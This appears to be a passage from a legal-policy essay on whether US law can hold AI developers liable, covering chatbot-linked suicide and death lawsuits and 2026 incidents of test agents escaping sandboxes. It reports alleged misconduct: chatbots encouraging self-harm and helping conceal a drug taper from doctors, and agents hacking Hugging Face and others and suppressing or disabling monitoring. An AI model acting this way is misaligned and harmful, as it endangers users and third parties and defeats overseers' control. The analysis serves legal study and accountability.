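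Admitting errors may also cost companies less than they fear. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and that claims were settled faster. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in Michigan may explain part of the fall. A hospital deals with one patient at a time, but an AI developer that admits to a flaw in a widely used model may invite thousands of claims at once, which gives it a much stronger reason to stay silent.

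## Applying the rules to injuries linked to chatbots

Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm that followed conversations with chatbots are the fullest test so far of whether American law can make an AI developer pay for an injury. None of the cases described here has reached a verdict, so the families' claims about the chatbots' part in the deaths are still allegations, even where they can quote the conversations.

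Provenance is easy to establish in most of these cases because one company trained the model, ran the chatbot, and usually still has the conversations. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died, his parents found more than 3,000 pages of his chats with ChatGPT, which OpenAI confirmed were authentic, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). OpenAI added that the chats did not show the full context. The families still have to prove that the chatbot was defective or its developer careless, and that the defect or carelessness caused the death.

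### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play celebrities, historical figures and invented characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued its owner, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots. It also alleged that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the company neither told her nor offered him help.

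Her claims included wrongful death, product liability and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, according to court papers cited in Garcia's (2025) testimony to a US Senate committee. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for central Florida let most of the case continue against the company, its founders and Google. She dismissed the emotional distress claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

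Conway treated the app as a product only in part. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as accepting product liability claims over defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that distinction, a claim could rest on the app's failure to check a user's age but not on a character's opinions about love. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers of a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher after eating poisonous mushrooms, and a federal appeals court similarly held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

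The company also argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. Her reason, quoted by Legal Newsline, was that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words.

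In early 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that Garcia's case ended before the court reached the merits. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can follow her ruling but do not have to. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

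### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8m to $9m a month, and estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m each. Disney had agreed to pay $20m for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, which would cover less than three months of those losses.

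The company hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it together, including lawsuits from Kentucky, which alleges that the chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania, which alleges that one posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem, because a Chapter 11 filing pauses most private lawsuits, and injured people who have not settled usually have to share whatever is left with other creditors. Garcia had a defendant that could pay because she also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders.

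Lawsuits were only one cause of the bankruptcy. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and in its court papers the company attributes its monthly losses to the cost of computing power and skilled staff. The sale shows another danger of storing conversations, because the company's privacy policy allows it to disclose users' chat transcripts when it sells itself or its assets, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

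### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and advised him on how to end his life. Their claims include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. They blame the chatbot's agreeableness and say in the complaint that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*).

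The stored conversations can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what OpenAI knew. The family alleges that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement, and that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son’s suicide* (2025). To prove this, they will need OpenAI's internal records and testimony from people who worked there.

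OpenAI expressed sympathy and said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines. It also said it had learned that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". If OpenAI knew this before Adam Raine died, his family has a much stronger claim that the company should have warned users or ended such conversations.

In February 2026, a judge ordered 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, to proceed together in San Francisco. The order, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lets one judge handle questions the cases share but does not decide who is right. The lawyers who requested it described eight of the cases. Five of those eight concern people who died, aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

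Four of the families argue that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and was therefore automatically negligent. This argument is difficult because the law covers only deliberate acts. Even if a chatbot's words look like encouragement, the families will probably have to show that people at OpenAI had the state of mind the crime requires.

One of the 12 cases concerns a bystander. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. Soelberg's estate is also suing, in federal court. OpenAI argued that the second lawsuit duplicated the first, but in April 2026 a judge let it continue. He reasoned that a chatbot might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, or the reverse, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on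 family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If a court accepted that description, the families would lose the claims that do not require them to prove carelessness, but they could still sue for negligence. The article therefore goes too far when it says the description would decide the case. As of 1 December 2026, it was unsettled whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

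### The Wan family's lawsuit

The closest real counterpart to the pharmacy example is the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, in February 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

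Their design argument uses OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the complaint's conclusion: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

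The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could set a firm rule, but not that a firm rule on all medical advice would be sensible. Dangerous advice about a drug is harder to recognise than a copied passage. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and a rule that broad would deprive many of them of useful answers. The family would have a better case for a narrow rule, such as never writing a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug without a doctor's involvement.

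To prove causation, the family must show that Wan would not have stopped the drug without ChatGPT and that stopping it caused her death. She began considering changing her medication after learning she would lose her job, because she feared the drug affected her speech. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication, but the level of the drug in her body was far below the usual range.

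The size of the record may help her parents with the first part. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times. Someone who keeps asking whether a plan is safe might well have abandoned it if the answer had been no.

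OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that the death involved an older model, which it has since withdrawn, and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. Neither point rebuts the claim that the older model was defective. California courts let claimants use a later safety improvement as evidence that a product was defective, though not as evidence of negligence, which gives OpenAI another reason to deny that ChatGPT is a product. When the first reports appeared, OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court and no judge had ruled on it.

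### Florida and the duty to warn

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state mainly argues that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, in breach of Florida's consumer protection law. Unlike a family suing over a death, the state can try to stop misleading claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and age-detection tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it’s downplaying safety issues*.

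In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction in the same case. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have to stop advertising ChatGPT as safe and giving it human-like traits, according to a Blaze Media opinion article, *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The injunction would turn a consumer lawsuit into something close to a licensing system, with a state judge deciding whether a developer could keep building new models. No ruling has been reported.

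Florida also opened a criminal investigation in April, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The investigation was still under way in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". Prosecutors would face a higher standard of proof than the state does in its civil case, and a defendant is normally guilty of helping someone commit a crime only if they intended to help.

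Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says that these lawsuits also mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Nine state courts may now consider similar arguments separately and reach different conclusions.

Victims of the Florida shooting are suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). That defense is harder to make in 41 lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the attacker's account over conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The claimants allege that two employees had found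 a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

OpenAI says that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also denies that it has a duty to protect third parties like the one California law places on psychotherapists. A court that recognised such a duty would have to word it carefully, because if only companies that review dangerous conversations had to act on them, some might stop reviewing, for the same reason that Ramakrishnan expects negligence law to discourage safety tests.

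### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a forum, for example, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum.

ChatGPT's answers fit this rule poorly because no other person wrote them. The law treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and a developer's model composes the answer. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's words. That argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but not when it writes an original plan for one person. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated text would not be protected,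 but a remark at a hearing has no legal force.

None of the chatbot cases described here has produced a reported ruling on Section 230. The nearest decisions concern social media. In November 2025, a California judge again refused to let the law block claims that platforms had harmed young users' mental health (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). Those claimants had to separate the platform's design from posts that other users wrote. Claimants in chatbot cases should have less difficulty, since the company supplied both the design and the words.

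### The First Amendment

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It restricts the government, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to damages awarded in private lawsuits, because a court orders the payment. A developer can therefore invoke it against a family that sues as well as against a state. OpenAI has done so in the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that conversations with chatbots are protected.

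*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's treatment of the question cursory and points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar lawsuits against other media for decades. The criticism is partly fair, because she accepted that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words but did not explain how far that right limits the claims. But unlike a film or a book, a chatbot can respond to a person who reveals that he is in danger, and the families are mainly complaining about how it responded.

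Claimants try to avoid the problem by challenging a chatbot's features instead of the ideas it expresses. A court could find a chatbot defective for lacking an age check or time limit without judging what it wrote. Agreeableness is harder to classify, because it is a design choice that users experience only through the chatbot's words. The Wan family's case depends even more on content, so it resembles the mushroom book case.

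The family's claim about practising medicine may help them here. A doctor who gives a patient careless advice cannot escape a malpractice lawsuit by calling the advice speech, and the family wants the court to treat ChatGPT's medical advice similarly. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Congress could settle the product question by passing the AI LEAD Act, but no statute can remove the constitutional defence. Developers could also use that defence against New Jersey's A5607.

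### What the lawsuits have changed

Companies have changed their products since the lawsuits began. Character Technologies settled five cases and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). OpenAI published plans for better crisis protections on the day the Raines sued, and it withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026.

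It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuits caused. The companies also faced investigations, new laws and bad publicity, and OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o before the Raines sued, as Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) recounts. Some of the lawsuits' influence was indirect. The Los Angeles Times credits them with prompting California's politicians to pass bills on chatbot safety.

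Courts have sometimes acted before an injury. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She was able to get this order because she already knew who threatened her and which chatbot he used, but a stranger in the same danger would have had no reason to sue.

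The public has learned a lot from the conversations about how chatbots behave over months of use, which short safety tests may not reveal. It has learned much less about what the developers knew. Settlements add to this problem by ending cases before a trial, where a company's internal records could become public. Even the conversations can remain secret. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI wants the attacker's full chat history kept under seal, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. British Columbia's government and the school district object that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and want to black out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December 2026, a court is due to hear a request from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* to open the records.

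## Applying the rules to break-ins by AI agents

The families suing OpenAI knew from the start which chatbot their relatives had used. A company that finds an intruder in its servers may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, and it has to find out whose agent it is before it can sue anyone. Three incidents in 2026 came to light in different ways.

### How the break-ins came to light

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards reduced. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet passed through another company's software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models got past that software on 9 July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.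 OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day. METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The attack on RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, happened earlier, in May, but took longer to explain. It involved hundreds of software packages and forced the registry to stop accepting new users for a time. According to Dickinson Wright, outside researchers later attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. As of 9 November, OpenAI had said it was investigating.

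On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

### What outsiders could have worked out

Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own and recovered a detailed record of about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to tests of AI hacking ability, so an investigator could have guessed that the intruder was an AI system looking for the answers to such a test. But several companies run these tests, and the agents had passed through an outside computer, so Hugging Face might have been able to trace them only to that computer using its own logs.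 It could have asked a court to make the computer's owner name the customer who was using it. OpenAI could check its own records to find out whether the agents were its own.

The RubyGems researchers worked without those records. Their evidence included code that looked machine-written and packages with "oai" in their names. This is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but anyone can put "oai" in a package name, and many companies' models write code. Without OpenAI's logs, a court might find it hard to treat the attribution as proven.

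The Australian government might never have learned whose agent had entered the portal if OpenAI had kept quiet. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own security tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three had not detected the activity.

Signed agent identifiers would help only if the developer's systems attached them to everything an agent sent, but an agent that escapes from a sandbox has already bypassed some of those systems. The developer's logs may have gaps for the same reason. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points to OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A law that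 requires developers to keep logs therefore also needs to require that their agents cannot alter those logs.

### Who answers for a system under internal test

Deciding which company should answer for the attack on Hugging Face was unusually easy once the source was known. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set their task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. It had no customer to whom it could have shifted the risk by contract.

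OpenAI could still argue that others contributed to the break-in. Its agents escaped through a flaw in someone else's software and exploited two flaws in the system Hugging Face used to process datasets. A court can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant's carelessness contributed to the loss. But overlooking a flaw is usually less serious than failing to contain software while testing its ability to exploit such flaws.

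A rule that covers the test is harder to find. Product liability probably does not cover it, either in America or under the European directive, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never released. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but the copies under test were not the ones customers used.

Two of the American bills discussed earlier would not help Hugging Face either. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm act covers development and training, so it could apply to a test, but this loss appears to fall far below its thresholds. New Jersey's A5607 protects only a chatbot's users. Unless a court accepts Porcaro's argument that advanced models are abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence, which does not require a sale.

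The evidence of carelessness looks fairly strong. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards while leaving them a route to the internet, and Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

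That reply has some legal weight, because courts judge care partly by industry practice, and Anthropic's containment failed too. But a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although carrying radios was not yet general practice.

A later incident may be stronger evidence of carelessness. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. By then OpenAI had already called the July attack a "warning shot", so it could hardly argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

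The May and June incidents are weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, because it learned of the Australian access only in August. A claimant would have to show that a careful company would have checked its records sooner, which is the difficulty Ramakrishnan predicted for negligence law.

### A loss that is only financial

Even if Hugging Face could prove carelessness, it might recover nothing, because negligence law generally does not compensate a purely financial loss. The company reported no effect on its customers' models or other services beyond the five datasets, so its loss probably consists of investigators' fees, repairs and staff time.

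California's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long gas leak drove thousands of families out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that businesses without property damage or injuries could not claim for lost income, because it saw no workable way to limit how many people could claim. The court allows exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship, such as when someone carries out work meant to benefit the claimant, but OpenAI did not run its test for Hugging Face's benefit.

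The court's worry about unlimited claims does not fit Hugging Face well, because the agents entered the systems of one identifiable company whose costs are easy to separate from everyone else's. The worry is more reasonable for the site's customers, since thousands of businesses could each claim for lost work if a break-in took the site offline for a day.

Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its servers, which are its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court rejected such a claim over mass emails that a former employee had sent to Intel's staff, because the emails did not damage or impair the company's computers. OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face would have a better argument than Intel did if it could show that this impaired the servers. But this kind of claim requires intentional interference,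 and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to access those servers.

A legislature can change the rule on financial loss. Senator Blackburn's March discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act would make developers liable for financial harm as well as injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already covers this kind of loss. A victim that has lost at least $5,000 can sue, and Alston & Bird lists investigation, repairs and lost business among the costs it may recover. But the Act generally applies only if a person intended the unauthorized access or at least knew about it. Negligence law covers carelessness but usually not financial loss, so Hugging Face may have no claim under either law.

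OpenAI did intend its agents to hack something, which makes the case harder than one in which an agent told to book a flight breaks into an airline's computers. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. If a man shoots at his neighbour and hits a passer-by, he is as guilty as if he had aimed at the passer-by. But the shooter meant to do something unlawful, whereas attacking your own test environment is legal.

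Cohen and colleagues suggest that a clause about recklessness might solve the problem. They argue that switching off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside could be reckless. However, the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must still be intentional.

The cases they cite don't remove this difficulty, because both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student who had written a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker damaged a customer's car with a software update it had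 sent on purpose.

Courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. Alston & Bird expects this doctrine, called wilful blindness, to matter for companies that give powerful agents broad goals and avoid asking how the agents achieve them. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requiring deliberate steps to avoid learning about a likely fact. Switching off alerts to avoid seeing them might meet that standard, but failing to read them probably would not.

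Intent is easier to prove once a victim has told the company to stop. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's agent kept shopping in customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The court applied the ordinary law on computer access to the agent's conduct, without considering whether a person had directed each visit. But Perplexity intended its agent to use Amazon's site, and Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI to stop until it knew the agents were OpenAI's.

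In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but the order doesn't change what they have to prove.

### Lawsuits by people who were not the victim

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it. No settlement between Hugging Face and OpenAI is publicly known. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), decided that somebody else should sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST, a non-profit, sued on 29 September, seeking an order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

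LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer or causes someone to enter it. To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Even if proven, that might not be enough, because a company can know that its agents are misbehaving inside a test without knowing that they have entered someone else's servers.

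The group also cites the California law that stops developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law as applying to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". LASST does not claim that any AI agents have hacked it, so OpenAI can argue that the law does not apply. The law also does not establish the missing knowledge, because it removes a defence without changing what a claimant has to prove.

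LASST's right to sue is uncertain too. It is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission. LASST would need to show similar costs, not counting those of the lawsuit itself.

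California has no such problem, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Bonta did so on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky conduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 on each of two OpenAI entities for every violation.

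The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation for each entity, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, which is trivial for a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars. If each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face counted, the total would be $88m. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

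None of this money would compensate Hugging Face for its costs. No court has tested California's allegations, and not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks on outsiders.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the intent gap in the federal hacking law. Hawley had outlined it in a newspaper article two days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill has separate rules for the two kinds of company:

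- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both rules carry civil and criminal liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences, according to MeriTalk.

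OpenAI would have been both the operator and the developer in July. It knew that the models could hack, because that was the purpose of the test. Hugging Face would have had to prove only that the safeguards were unreasonable, not that anyone wanted the models to enter its servers. If the bill let it claim the same costs that hacking victims can claim now, it could recover what it spent on investigation and repairs. The bill would not apply to the July attack itself, at least in a criminal case, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

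The operator rule is awkward because recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and courts have only applied it to people. If the agent has to be reckless, a judge must decide what a program knew. Hawley's own summary avoids this problem by making users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", so the user has to be reckless rather than the agent.

The developer rule is clearer but severe. Almost any model that writes good code can probably find security flaws, so most leading developers would have reason to know that their agents could hack. Their liability would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Courts ordinarily decide this in negligence cases, but under this rule a developer that misjudged what was reasonable could be committing a crime. Murphy said the heads of AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Criminal law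 seldom imprisons people for carelessness that kills nobody, and the threat of prison would give employees a strong reason not to write down their doubts about a test.

The existing Act bars civil claims for negligent software design, so Congress would also have to add an exception. Without one, a developer could argue that the bar covers claims over poor safeguards.

A jury would also have to decide whether an open-weight developer's safeguards were ever reasonable, given that anyone can remove them. The law might discourage companies from testing whether their models can hack, although it should mainly discourage tests without adequate containment.

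The bill was still a proposal on 9 November. Congress had been out of session before the midterm elections and had not passed any federal AI law, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill will need to be reintroduced in January, like other unfinished bills.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released her own bill, the CLAIM Act, as a discussion draft on 7 October, without introducing it. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, says it is meant to help injured people claim damages.

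Its focus on third parties suits break-ins by agents, because the victims often have no contract with the developer. Such a law would help a company like Hugging Face only if it counted purely financial loss as harm and covered models still being tested internally. If Congress also passed Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which includes a duty to report serious incidents, victims would have both an easier claim and a better chance of finding out whom to sue.

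### Whether liability or disclosure should come first

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. At the hearing, Hawley compared AI agents to other faulty products and said their makers should pay for the damage. His bill sets a weaker standard than the comparison implies, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing.

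Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave Hawley the most support. He testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair practices could already hold AI companies responsible, but that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A victim like Hugging Face would then not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, but Congress would still have to let victims recover purely financial losses.

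METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work and when agents misbehave, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. He also warned that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them closely, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. His case for disclosure does not depend on anyone winning a lawsuit, because other developers can learn from an incident whether or not it caused a loss.

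Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. He also wanted a requirement to preserve the reasoning that agents write down, which could later be evidence in court. However, he warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that people cannot understand, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). If they did, the preserved reasoning would be much less useful to a jury.

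The same report describes testimony from Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, about an AI model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. Existing law handles that case better because a human attacker supplied the intent.

Most Republicans on the subcommittee were less interested in either approach. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards, and Richard Blumenthal said the voluntary pledge that AI executives had signed the day before was unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

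Painter's side has the better argument about order in the case of break-ins, because a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue. Suppose a developer's tests lead to ten break-ins a year, each costing the victim $3m, and strict liability makes the developer pay every victim that identifies it. A better containment system would cost $6m a year and prevent eight of the ten. If only a third of victims notice the intruder, as in Anthropic's three cases, and half of those trace it to the developer, one victim in six can claim. The table compares this with a rule that makes the developer notify every victim.

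| | Damages without the system | Damages with the system | Developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must find the source themselves | $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Developer must notify every victim | $30m | $6m | $24m |

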